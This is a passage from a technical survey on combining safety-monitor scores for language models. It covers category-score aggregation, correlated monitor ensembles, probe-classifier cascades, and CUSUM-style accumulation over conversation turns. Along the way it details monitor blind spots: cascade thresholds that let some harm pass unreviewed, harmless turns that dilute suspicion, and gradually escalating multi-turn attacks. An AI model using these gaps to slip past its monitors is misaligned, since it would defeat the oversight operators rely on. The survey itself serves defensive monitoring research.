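| A | B | Factor if unsafe | Factor if safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | 0.144 × e⁴ = 7.86 | 0.216 × e⁴ = 11.79 |
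| True | False | 0.096 × e⁴ = 5.24 | 0.144 × e² = 1.06 |
| False | True | 0.096 × e⁴ = 5.24 | 0.144 × e² = 1.06 |
| True | True | 0.064 × e⁴ = 3.49 | 0.096 × e⁰ = 0.10 |
| Total | | 21.84 | 14.02 |

The probability of "unsafe" is 21.84 ÷ (21.84 + 14.02), or about 0.61. If only one category scores 0.4 and the other scores 0, the probability is about 0.50, and if both score 0, it stays at 0.40. The highest of the three input scores is 0.4 in every case, so a union rule with thresholds of 0.5 passes all of them.

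With direct rules only, each category score s with a rule of weight w multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 1 ÷ (1 − s(1 − e⁻ʷ)), so the calculation amounts to adding the logarithms of these factors, as with log likelihood ratios. No category score can lower the odds. At a weight of 2, a score of 0 leaves them unchanged, 0.4 multiplies them by 1.5, and 1 multiplies them by 7.4.

Indirect rules correct some of the double counting. For example, we can add the rule "self-harm instructions implies self-harm", also with a weight of 2. Worlds in which "self-harm instructions" is true and "self-harm" is false then count for less, and the probability in the worked case falls from 0.61 to 0.57. If "self-harm instructions" scores 0.4 and "self-harm" scores 0, which makes little sense for these categories, the rule lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.42.

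The number of worlds doubles with every category, so 13 categories plus "unsafe" produce 16,384 worlds. Kang and Li therefore grouped related categories and processed one group at a time. This cut the reasoning time to about 6% of what it took without grouping, with the same average accuracy.

### Does R²-Guard catch sub-threshold combinations?

Kang and Li compared R²-Guard with taking the maximum of the same category scores, which came from three classifiers. R²-Guard had a mean AUPRC of 0.869 across six datasets, against 0.816 for the maximum, and scored higher on each. The largest gain, from 0.653 to 0.758, was on a benchmark the researchers built. On the other five, R²-Guard averaged 0.892 and the maximum averaged 0.849. AUPRC accounts for false positives, and R²-Guard also improved on XSTest, a dataset designed to expose exaggerated caution, so the gain isn't simply a result of flagging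 more.

The attack results are less informative because the test set contained only harmful prompts, so a rule that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Under six attacks that tried to disguise harmful prompts, R²-Guard detected 98.7% on average and the maximum detected 74.7%. Both methods used a cut-off of 0.5, but their false-positive rates at that cut-off may have differed. Adding two attacks that reword the prompt lowered the averages to 86.0% and 66.5%. Against one of these, R²-Guard detected 58.1% and the maximum detected 55.7%. Kang and Li point out that rewording can make a prompt less harmful, for example by turning a gun into a water gun.

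R²-Guard's main method for training the weights has a bigger problem. It uses simulated examples with randomly drawn category scores, and labels an example unsafe if any score exceeds 0.5 and safe otherwise, which is the union rule itself. An example with two categories at 0.4 and none above 0.5 therefore counts as safe. Training pushes the weights towards that answer, though R²-Guard may still flag the example because its smooth formula can't fully reproduce a sharp cut-off.

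They also trained weights on real labelled examples from two datasets, and these performed about as well as the weights trained on simulated examples. If combinations of moderate scores had carried much extra information in those datasets, the weights trained on real labels should have performed better. This is only indirect evidence, since the datasets may contain few such combinations.

The experiments show that using all the scores can rank content better than using only the highest, at least with classifiers from 2024 and earlier. They don't show how much harm R²-Guard catches when every score is below its threshold, because Kang and Li didn't report those cases separately. They also didn't compare R²-Guard with an ordinary weighted sum of the same scores. The improvement might come mostly from averaging out the errors of three classifiers, which a simple sum would also do.

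### Tuning the thresholds together

A simpler approach keeps the union rule and chooses its thresholds jointly. Son, Baek and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* for platforms that buy separate scores for things like weapons, blood and rude gestures. Each platform writes its own rule for combining the scores. A children's platform, for example, might remove an image if it shows a child and either a weapon or violence.

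The method searches for the thresholds that detect the most harmful content while keeping precision at a chosen level. It first converts each score to a rank, so that unevenly distributed scores are easier to handle. It then adjusts all the thresholds by gradient descent, using a smooth curve in place of the yes/no step at each threshold and a penalty for missing the precision target.

On Korean hate speech with nine categories, joint tuning detected 94.4% of harmful items at 90% precision, compared with 90.7% for both a uniform threshold of 0.5 and a model trained specifically for the policy. At 95% precision, the trained model detected slightly more than joint tuning (86.9% compared with 85.3%), and the uniform threshold couldn't reach that precision. On 23,596 items from a large mobile app, joint tuning at 98.5% precision detected 6.5% more than thresholds chosen by the company's experts.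 The researchers seem to have measured detection on the same data they used for tuning, which favours their method, though probably not by much because it fits only nine or ten thresholds.

Joint tuning allocates the allowed false alarms to the categories where they catch the most harm, and it takes only seconds and no retraining. It still misses harmful messages whose scores all fall below their thresholds, but rules with "and" could catch some of them. For example, an operator could flag any message that scores above 0.7 in any category, or above 0.5 for both harassment and threats. This resembles the hybrid rule, but it covers only the pairs of categories that someone has listed.

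### Content that breaks several rules at once

Adding scores helps only if the monitor raises the score for each violation. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can name every rule that a text breaks. The test used 1,400 items, 980 of them harmful, and a language model created some of the items by merging short texts on related topics. By design, 81% of the harmful items broke at least two rules, so this figure doesn't measure how often that happens in ordinary traffic.

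The models often found the main violation and missed the others. DeepSeek-v3.1 named 86% of an item's violations on average, Claude Sonnet 4 named 81% and Kimi K2 named 64%. The models did worst on rare categories. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.79 over all violations together but only 0.54 when each of the 12 categories counted equally. The rarest categories had fewer than 50 examples each, so their individual results are uncertain. Stronger models have since replaced all of these.

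Missing the second violation matters little under a union rule but more under a sum, because the sum depends on the secondary scores. The models in this test gave labels rather than scores, so a monitor that fails to name a violation may still give it a slightly raised score.

Using a specialist model for each type of harm hasn't solved the problem either. Mo and colleagues trained five specialists, used another model to send each conversation to the relevant ones, and combined their outputs with a union rule. The system classified 89.2% of conversations correctly as safe or unsafe, the same as the best single model trained on the same data, and was slightly better at naming the harm categories. On data from sources not seen in training, it was 87.1% accurate, compared with 84.8% for the best single model.

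### A single severity score

Another option is to have one model read the content and return a single score for how severe the harm is. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to score severity from 0 to 100 and name one harm category. A strict platform can flag content that scores 20 or more, a moderate one 40 or more, and a lenient one 60 or more.

To create the training scores, the researchers gave a language model written criteria for each category, such as how clear the intent is and how far the harm could reach. They then adjusted its scores to agree with existing safe/unsafe labels. Even then, the scores matched human annotators' judgments on only 72% of prompts and 65% of responses.

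FlexGuard's average F1 over the three levels of strictness was 81.8% for prompts and 80.3% for responses, compared with 77.3% and 77.4% for the best competing systems. On public benchmarks with fixed safe/unsafe labels, it had little or no advantage, scoring 84.0% for prompts against 84.4% for the best competitor, and 88.3% for responses against 87.6%. Its main benefit is therefore that operators can move the threshold without losing much accuracy.

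The scores used for training mattered more than the numerical scale. A version trained to give scores from 0 to 100 using only safe/unsafe labels had an average F1 of 64.6% for prompts, about the same as the 64.3% for a model trained to answer yes or no. Training on scores based on the written criteria raised the average F1 to 77.9% after adjustment, and a further stage of reinforcement learning produced the final result.

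A single severity score avoids double counting between categories because there are no separate category scores to add. It could also reflect that an insult, a vague threat and a hint about self-harm together amount to bullying. It is unclear whether FlexGuard's score does this. Its criteria describe severity within each category, and each training item has only one category, so the model may have learned to score only the worst element.

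### Harmless text that touches many categories

A news report on a war-crimes trial might score 0.3 for each of hate, threatening hate, harassment, threatening harassment and violence. These scores, and their total of 1.5, are the same as in the example of the threat. R²-Guard's formula gives the news report a 0.66 probability of being unsafe, using a direct unsafe score of 0.3, direct rules only and weights of 2. Some systems for scoring conversations raise the score further when a user touches on several categories, which would count against a history student or a nurse.

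In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) submitted 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which flagged 2.4% of them. Violence accounted for 81.5% of the flagged content, although OpenAI's description of the endpoint excludes neutral accounts of violence in context. The flagged pages included an account of the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter, a page on human rights in Turkmenistan, and descriptions of police dramas. Under a union rule, then, violence caused most of the false alarms, and raising its threshold would probably remove many of them. The researchers didn't report what summing the category scores would have flagged.

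A union rule can flag far more content when the monitors are stricter. Smith, Grossman and colleagues (2026), in *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles*, collected ratings from three companies that tell advertisers which pages to avoid. At least one company rated 44% of the articles unsafe, and 52% of those from sites that focus on breaking and general news. The companies disagreed on 42% of the articles that all three rated. One company rated an article unsafe for "Illegal and Recreational Drugs" but safe for "Drugs", so an operator can't assume that real scores will reflect even the obvious relations between categories. The 44% figure shows how fast flags accumulate when any one of several cautious monitors can raise them, though it is not a realistic false-positive rate for AI safety monitoring, because advertisers avoid plenty of material that nobody would call harmful.

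Whether a flag is a mistake depends on the policy. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) includes a criterion based only on appearance, which counts content as unsafe if sensitive expressions are explicit, repeated, severe or dominant. A detailed article on a massacre could be unsafe under this criterion without promoting harm. The paper also describes models that blocked requests because they mentioned harmful procedures. This was an error under the criterion being tested, but it might be reasonable on many platforms.

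Dong and colleagues found that models adjust poorly to differences between platforms' rules. When GPT-4.1 applied the rules of a shopping site that forbids all insults, 72% of its flags were correct, but only 51% were correct when it applied the rules of an esports chat that permits most insults.

Operators can also make the rule depend on context. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for image moderation, has one policy that blocks an image if any of 11 conditions holds, from real weapons to the promotion of eating disorders. Another policy, for serious news and history, permits real graphic violence and extremist symbols in news or historical records, and self-harm content in medical or mental-health education. A weighted sum could allow for such contexts by giving a "news or education" score a negative weight. The size of that weight should be limited, or anyone could get harmful content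 through by presenting it as a news report.

An operator who wants to add category scores could start with the public set of Wikipedia pages that Dai and colleagues collected. Running them through OpenAI's endpoint would show how many false alarms a sum causes compared with the union rule. The operator would also need harmful messages with several moderate scores, to check whether the sum catches more of them than the union rule when both flag the same number of harmless pages.

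## Do several monitors together beat the best single one?

Several monitors beat the best single one if they make different mistakes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) found that a probe on a model's internal activity and a separate classifier stopped more attacks together than either did alone. But monitors often make the same mistakes, and ten that do can be less useful than two that don't. Giving a weak monitor too much weight can also make the combination perform worse than the best monitor alone.

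### What shared errors do to a total

In the earlier example, harm raised each of the ten monitors' scores by 1, and a correlation of 0.3 between every pair cut the detection rate of their total score from 80% to 25%. The correlation could be higher if the monitors were trained on similar data and all react to the word "poison" in a question about rats in a barn.

At a correlation of 0.5, the same calculation gives a threshold of 17.25 and a detection rate of about 16%. If the threshold were instead set at 7.36, as if the monitors were independent, it would flag about 16% of harmless content, sixteen times the allowed share.

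| Monitors | Correlation between each pair | Harm detected, flagging 1% of harmless content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 9% |
| 2 | 0 | 18% |
| 10 | 0 | 80% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 16% |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 18% |

Adding scores averages out the errors that are peculiar to each monitor, but not the errors they share. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measure the loss with a standard formula for the effective number of independent monitors, where n is the actual number and ρ is the average correlation:

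effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten monitors with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8, independent monitors. Adding more monitors with the same correlation ρ never raises that number above 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

The correlations that matter are those between monitors' scores within harmless content and within harmful content. If an operator measures correlation across both kinds together, good monitors will look strongly correlated because harm raises all their scores.

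When one monitor is much weaker than another, adding their scores with equal weights can detect less harm than the stronger monitor alone. Suppose harm raises one score by 2 standard deviations and a second, independent score by 0.5. The first monitor alone detects 37% of the harm at a 1% false-positive rate. Equal weights lower detection to 29%, because the second monitor adds as much random variation as the first but only a quarter as much signal. The best weights, four to one in favor of the first monitor, raise detection to 40%.

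A monitor can also detect harm on its own and still add nothing to a better one. For two normally distributed scores with correlation ρ, this happens when harm raises the weaker score by exactly ρ times as much as the stronger one. For example, if ρ is 0.5 and harm raises the stronger score by 2 and the weaker score by 1, the best weight for the weaker monitor is zero.

Under a union rule, harm gets through only if every monitor misses it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often two models make the same mistake. For two monitors that miss shares m₁ and m₂ of harmful content, it becomes:

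P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the monitors' misses, not between their scores. If two monitors each miss 20%, together they miss 4% when their misses are independent and 12% when ρ is 0.5. Even in the worse case, the pair misses less than one monitor alone, but the second monitor adds its own false alarms.

### How often real monitors err together

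Most measurements of shared errors come from language models acting as judges, which grade answers or choose the better of two. Hossain and colleagues tested ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21, so by the formula the ten count as about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges from seven model families count as about two.

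Better judges shared more of their errors. Hossain and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were 91 to 93% accurate on the main dataset. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three count as only 1.4 independent judges. Using different companies' models didn't help much. Among the six frontier judges in the study, the error correlation averaged 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models.

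Mixing strong and weak judges gave the most independent evidence but not always the best decisions. Six frontier judges and five small ones together counted as 3.8 independent judges, and their majority vote was right 91.5% of the time. The majority vote of just three frontier judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, was right 93.3% of the time. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed group did better, at 71.3% against 68.0% for the three frontier judges. Those three averaged 71% individually, so the vote of all eleven judges was about as accurate as one of the three alone, on average.

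Gorbett and colleagues found a similar limit when they had 15 open-weight models decide whether statements were true. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 when the researchers used one kind of probe to read the models' internal activity. Yet the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Across individual pairs, the share ranged from 0.5% to 29%. An operator would therefore do better to measure each candidate monitor's accuracy and how often each pair misses the same cases than to pick models by developer.

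Judging truth or quality isn't the same as detecting harm, but a test of actual safeguards was no more encouraging. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, using an automated attack that adapted to each safeguard in turn. The attack succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguard. A guard model reduced this to 3%, and voting over altered copies of the prompt reduced it to 65%. The other five safeguards made no measurable difference.

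Against this attack, nearly all the protection came from one safeguard, while the others still added false alarms. The full stack refused 83% of harmless test prompts, although the researchers had estimated 60% from testing the safeguards separately. These prompts resemble harmful ones, so the refusal rate for ordinary traffic should be much lower. The guard model let 19% through with a second kind of attack, so the best single safeguard may not always lead by the same margin.

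Any set of monitors will miss some of the same harmful requests, because some requests are easier to get past all of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated how easily the attack obtained each kind of harmful answer from the unprotected model. Accounting for this removed 71% of the correlation between the six safeguards other than the guard model.

### Votes from different models

Some systems combine yes/no votes instead of scores. With three monitors, a union rule flags if any monitor votes yes, and a majority vote flags if at least two do. A majority vote misses any harm that only one monitor detects.

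*HeteroGuard* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) had three small language models vote on whether responses to 5,000 prompts were harmful. It tested all 20 combinations of three models from a pool of six and compared them with three copies of Llama-3.1-8B. A much larger language model supplied the correct answers. Responses with more votes for "harmful" were more likely to be harmful, with the largest increase between one vote and two. A union rule discards this information, but an operator could use it by logging responses with one vote, reviewing those with two and blocking those with three.

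The comparison between mixed models and copies is less clear. The table gives the median of the 20 mixed groups for each of the five models whose responses the groups judged.

| Model that wrote the responses | Detection, mixed | Detection, copies | False positives, mixed | False positives, copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 43.6% | 49.6% | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| GLM-4-32B-0414 | 41.4% | 51.4% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
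| phi-4 | 21.6% | 30.6% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.5% | 37.9% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.2% | 36.6% | 12.9% | 4.8% |

In every row, the group that detected more harm also raised more false alarms. Chen and colleagues emphasise the two GLM models, where a larger share of the mixed groups' flags were correct (52.5% against 43.6%, and 28.7% against 23.6%). But the mixed groups also missed more harm on those models, and making a single monitor stricter about what it flags could produce a similar trade-off. To show that diversity helps, the researchers would have to compare the groups at the same false-positive rate. The copies were also all of Llama-3.1-8B, so some of the difference may come from how readily that model calls a response harmful.

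*Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control* gives clearer evidence for diversity, reporting that combining different monitors helped more than combining identical ones.

### A probe with a classifier

In their ensemble experiments, Cunningham and colleagues held the false-positive rate fixed by setting every monitor and every combination to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They used about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get a Claude model to give dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The monitors had not been trained on any exchanges from these people.

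The comparison covered three monitors. One was a linear probe that read the activity in every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. The other two were language models that read the text of the exchange, one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other about a third of that size. The probe alone let through about 1.4% of the attacks, almost matching the Haiku classifier and beating the smaller one.

The researchers combined two monitors by taking a weighted average of their logits. The logit of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), and for a calibrated monitor it equals the log likelihood ratio plus a constant. Averaging logits with equal weights therefore ranks content in the same order as adding log likelihood ratios, which is the ideal rule when the scores are independent. The researchers reset the threshold for each combination, so the average could flag exchanges that neither monitor would have flagged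 alone.

The probe and the Haiku classifier together let through the fewest attacks, substantially fewer than either alone. Combining the two classifiers gave only a modest improvement, even though it costs more to run. On the attack exchanges, the two classifiers' scores were also more strongly correlated with each other than the probe's scores were with the Haiku classifier's. This fits the idea that the probe and the Haiku classifier do better together because they make different mistakes.

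The researchers chose each pair's weights to minimise successful attacks on the same exchanges they used for the comparison. A weight of 0 or 1 means using one monitor alone, so a combination could hardly do worse than the better of its two monitors. But the pair of classifiers was tuned the same way and gained little. Equal weights also worked almost as well as the best ones for the probe and classifier, so tuning probably explains only a small part of their gain.

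The reason the probe added so much is less clear. It could be because the probe reads internal activity instead of text, or because it draws on a larger model than either classifier does. Reading internal activity doesn't by itself make probes independent of each other. Gorbett and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between two models' probes (0.28) as between two models' written answers (0.25). However, they compared probes with probes and answers with answers, and the promising combination is one probe with one text monitor.

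Probes and text monitors seem to have different strengths. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on long records of AI agents at work. It detected 93.1% of the harmful passages, while a text monitor based on the model Kimi K3 detected 72.7%, with both set to flag at most 5% of harmless records in a calibration set. On single requests without a long history, text monitors did better when false-positive rates were kept low, so neither kind is best for an operator who handles both kinds of traffic.

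### The production system

Running a classifier on every exchange is expensive, so the system that Cunningham and colleagues built for production is a cascade. The probe reads everything. If its score passes a first threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system computes a final score:

final score = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

Anthropic ran the combined system in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% additional computation for a system protecting Claude Opus 4.

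Paid testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the new system and found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. An earlier cascade that used two classifiers and no probe had five in 569,000 attempts. The new rate is lower, about 0.005 per thousand attempts against 0.009, but it is based on a single vulnerability. If the new system were exactly as vulnerable as the earlier one, testers would still have had about a 48% chance of finding one vulnerability or none. The earlier cascade refused slightly less real traffic, 0.036%. The clearest improvement is that the new system needs only about an eighth as much computing.

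### What a cascade lets through

This cascade refuses an exchange only if the probe's score is above the first threshold and the final score is above the second. It works like an AND rule, so an exchange just below the first threshold passes even if the classifier would have given it a very high score, because the system never computes the weighted sum for that exchange.

Suppose the first monitor in a cascade escalates 5.5% of harmless content, and some kind of harm doesn't change that monitor's score but raises an independent second monitor's score by 4. If both monitors scored all content, the sum of their scores would detect 69% of this harm at a 1% false-positive rate. The cascade can detect at most 5.5% of it, because the first monitor escalates this harm no more often than harmless content.

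The remedy is to set the first threshold low. For their earlier cascade, Cunningham and colleagues chose a threshold at which the first classifier flagged the vast majority of the attacks in Anthropic's internal test data. About 10% of traffic then went to the second classifier. A low threshold is practical because a false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing but doesn't by itself cause a refusal. But this method only ensures that the first stage escalates attacks like those already in the test data.

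The first monitor also has to separate harmful from harmless content well. If its scores follow the same bell curve as in the earlier examples, harmful content must score about 3.9 standard deviations higher on average than harmless content for the monitor to escalate 99% of harmful content and only 5.5% of harmless content.

In return, a cascade greatly reduces false alarms. *Agentic Security* (2026) points out that when two stages err independently, their detection rates multiply, and so do their false alarm rates. If the first stage flags 98% of harmful and 10% of harmless content, and the second flags 95% and 1%, the cascade flags 93.1% and 0.1%. If the stages tend to flag the same harmless content, the cascade flags more than 0.1% of it. If they tend to miss the same harmful content, the cascade detects more than 93.1%, because the second stage catches more of what the first one escalates.

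*SilentCall* (2026) measured this trade on 10,007 commands issued by AI agents. A small classifier caught every malicious command but also flagged 16.35% of the harmless ones. Having a language model check the flagged commands reduced the false positive rate to 4.45% without losing any detections. Using a smaller language model for the check made detection worse, because it cleared two malicious commands that the classifier had caught. The benefit can also be small when both stages work well. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found only small gains from cascades because two different kinds of judge made mistakes in the same places.

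Google DeepMind's version also lets the first monitor flag requests by itself. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) set two thresholds on a probe used to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Requests that score below the lower threshold pass, those above the upper one are flagged, and a language model decides the rest. The upper threshold works like the single-score test in a hybrid rule. With the language model reading about 8% of requests, the cascade had a lower error rate than the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide and mostly overlapped. As with Anthropic's first threshold, a harmful request that scores below the lower threshold still passes without further review.

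A cascade can avoid the gap if the second monitor reads everything the first one passed. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) describes such a design, in which the system flags content if either monitor does (a union rule). This saves little compute because the first monitor passes nearly all traffic. In Anthropic's system, the classifier would have to read the 94.5% of exchanges that the probe doesn't escalate.

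The operator could use less compute by sending the classifier only a random sample of those exchanges. Sampling 1% of them would increase the classifier's workload by about a sixth. This would block very few attacks, but it could reveal a common kind of harm that the probe misses. The operator could then retrain the probe or lower the first threshold.

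## How should suspicion add up over the turns of a conversation?

The right method depends on what the monitor reads. If it scores each turn by itself, the system needs a running total that suspicious turns raise and harmless turns lower. If it rereads the whole conversation before giving each score, a single threshold on the latest score can work about as well as more elaborate rules. Averaging the turn scores is a poor choice because the average can't exceed the highest score.

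A conversation has no fixed length, and the system has to decide again after every turn. Each decision is another chance for a false alarm, so the false-positive rate for conversations is the share of harmless conversations that a rule flags at least once.

### Peak plus accumulation

Corll replaced the average with a score that starts from the most suspicious turn and adds to it. The software compares each user message with lists of suspicious phrases in several categories, such as claims that an administrator has approved the request. Most categories have a weight of 0.3 to 0.5, and a turn's score is the sum of the weights of the categories it matches, up to 1. The conversation's score, also limited to 1, is:

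score = highest turn score + 0.45 × (share of turns that match anything) + 0.15 × (number of categories matched − 1) + bonuses

The software adds a bonus of 0.2 when the scores keep rising over at least three turns, and 0.7 when the user keeps sending nearly the same message. It blocks the conversation at 0.7.

If four turns each score 0.5 in the same category, the conversation scores 0.5 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.95 and the software blocks it. If only the last of four turns matches, with a score of 0.3, the total is about 0.41 and the conversation passes.

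In Corll's test, the rule detected 534 of 588 attacks (90.8%) and flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations (1.20%). Nearly all the harmless conversations were real ones from WildChat, but Corll wrote nine of the attacks by hand and assembled the other 579 from sentences in single-message attacks. Those sentences belonged to four of the categories the software looks for, so the phrase lists probably recognised them more easily than they would a real attacker's wording.

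The artificial attacks also made the results very sensitive to one setting. Raising the weight on the share of matching turns from 0.375 to 0.4 increased detection from 77.4% to 89.8%, because many attacks consisted entirely of turns scoring 0.3 and the higher weight brought them all to the threshold of 0.7. Real attacks are unlikely to be so uniform. Corll reports choosing the settings on separate data, but the tuning chart covers the same numbers of attacks and harmless conversations as the final test, so the two sets may have overlapped.

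Harmless turns dilute the score because they lower the share of turns that match. When the highest turn score is 0.5 and all matches are in one category, the software blocks the conversation only if at least four turns in nine match. When the highest score is 0.3, eight in nine must match. Of the 54 attacks that the rule missed, 15 began with harmless turns that diluted the score.

Very short conversations have the opposite problem. If a conversation has two user messages, a single match at 0.5 gives it a score of 0.725 (0.5 + 0.45 × 0.5), and the software blocks it. The WildChat conversations all had at least three user messages, so the test may have missed many false alarms of this kind.

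The rule detected none of the attacks in two other datasets. One of them, SafeMTData, contains conversations that escalate gradually in innocent language. The rule has nothing to accumulate if every turn scores zero. Corll left both datasets out of the main results because phrase lists can't detect such attacks.

### CUSUM

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a rule that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for noticing when a manufacturing process has drifted off target. It keeps a running total that can't fall below zero:

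Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + xₜ)

Here Gₜ is the total after turn t, and xₜ is the evidence from that turn, positive if the turn looks suspicious and negative if it looks harmless. The total starts at zero, and the system raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. Ideally, xₜ is the turn's log likelihood ratio.

Suppose a suspicious turn adds 0.8 to the total, a harmless turn subtracts 0.5, and the alarm goes off when the total reaches 4. The amounts added and subtracted are the log likelihood ratios for a monitor that flags about 54% of turns as suspicious in harmful conversations and about 24% in harmless ones. If every turn is suspicious, the total reaches 4 at turn 5. If suspicious and harmless turns alternate, each pair adds only 0.3, and the alarm goes off at turn 23. If two harmless turns follow each suspicious one, the total returns to zero after each group of three and never exceeds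 0.8, however long the conversation lasts.

On average, the total rises only if more than 5 turns in 13 (38%) look suspicious. An operator can lower this threshold by subtracting less for turns that look harmless. With a deduction of 0.3, the third pattern sets off the alarm at turn 49. But harmless conversations, in which 24% of turns look suspicious, would then lower the total by an average of only 0.03 per turn instead of 0.18. False alarms would become much more common.

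CUSUM has the shortest, or nearly the shortest, worst-case delay in detecting that a conversation has turned harmful, among rules with the same average time between false alarms. This holds only if the evidence is negative on average in harmless conversation and positive on average once the attack begins. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested that condition on attacks that split a harmful goal over four turns, running 1,000 conversations with each of six open-weight models. CUSUM caught 12.11% of the attacks that succeeded, with a false-positive rate of 15.1%, so flagging conversations at random would have worked at least as well.

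Pratap and colleagues conclude that splitting the goal removed the upward drift that CUSUM needs. Four turns also leave little time to accumulate evidence, since the alarm in the example above takes five turns to trigger even when every turn is suspicious. When the individual turns give no signal, a monitor has to read the whole task together, which the next section covers.

### SafeDream and its baseline

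CUSUM can do much better with a better monitor. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a risk score computed from the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight language model. After each user message, and before the model answers, the system converts the risk score to log-odds, subtracts a baseline and adds the result to the running total.

If the total is fairly high but still below the alarm threshold, the system simulates the next three turns sixteen times, eight with messages drawn from attacks and eight with harmless messages. If the attack simulations end with much higher totals than the harmless ones, the system raises the alarm early.

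SafeDream detected 88.7% of the about 30,000 attacks in the main benchmark, with a false-positive rate of 7.9%. Its alarm came an average of 1.11 turns before the model first gave a harmful answer. The strongest competitor, TARS, retrains the model to refuse harmful requests. It detected 85.4% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 5.9%, but only 0.38 turns ahead.

SafeDream also worked on SafeMTData, with an F1 score of 0.904 and a false-positive rate of 8.0%. Corll's rule had detected nothing on that dataset. The two rules accumulate evidence differently, but the more important difference is probably that SafeDream's monitor, unlike Corll's phrase lists, can respond to innocent wording.

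CUSUM's own contribution is less clear. Removing it raised detection to 93.8% and made the alarms earlier, but also raised the false-positive rate to 13.8%. A stricter threshold might have produced a similar trade-off.

The harmless test conversations also contained unusually few messages that looked suspicious. GPT-4o wrote the conversations on the same topics as the attacks, and the researchers replaced any in which a safety classifier flagged a turn. Real users sometimes write harmless messages that look suspicious, so the false-positive rate would probably be higher on real traffic.

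The baseline also causes a problem in long conversations. Yan and colleagues subtract the average log-odds of harmless conversations, so a harmless turn adds zero on average. They expect this to keep the total near zero, but because the total can't go below zero, random variation gradually pushes it up, and there is no downward drift to bring it back.

Quality control practitioners usually subtract more than the normal average. According to *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), the best extra deduction is half the shift that the chart should detect. If harm raises a score by one standard deviation, each harmless turn should lower the total by half a standard deviation on average. The log likelihood ratio in the ten-monitor example has the same deduction.

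The table shows roughly how many harmless conversations would cause a false alarm under each baseline. The estimates assume independent, normally distributed scores and an alarm threshold of 5 standard deviations.

| Length of harmless conversation | Baseline at the harmless average | Baseline half a standard deviation higher |
|---|---|---|
| 5 turns | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 20 turns | 33% | 1% |
| 50 turns | 75% | 4% |

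*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives a matching figure for the higher baseline. A chart with these settings that detects both increases and decreases runs for an average of 465 observations before a false alarm. A chart that detects only increases would run for about twice as long, but for only about 38 observations if its baseline were set at the harmless average.

The higher baseline also slows detection, because harmful turns add less to the total. In short conversations, an operator could compensate for either baseline by adjusting the threshold. SafeDream's test conversations averaged about five turns on the main benchmark and nine on SafeMTData, so the results don't show what happens after 50 turns.

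*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) describes a CUSUM with the same baseline as SafeDream's, and also with no extra deduction in its main setting, but it runs over the words of a single prompt. Its threshold comes from labelled prompts, which should work if the prompts in actual use are about the same length.

### A running likelihood ratio

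Even with a good baseline, CUSUM will raise a false alarm if a harmless conversation goes on long enough. In the example with an alarm threshold of 4, this takes a few hundred turns on average. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that lets the operator limit the share of harmless conversations that the system ever flags, whatever their length.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, use a running likelihood ratio for this purpose. Applied to harm, it is:

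Mₜ = (probability of the scores so far in a harmful conversation) ÷ (probability of the scores so far in a harmless conversation)

The ratio starts at 1, and the system raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 1/α, where α is the false-positive rate the operator allows. To flag at most 1% of harmless conversations, the threshold has to be 100.

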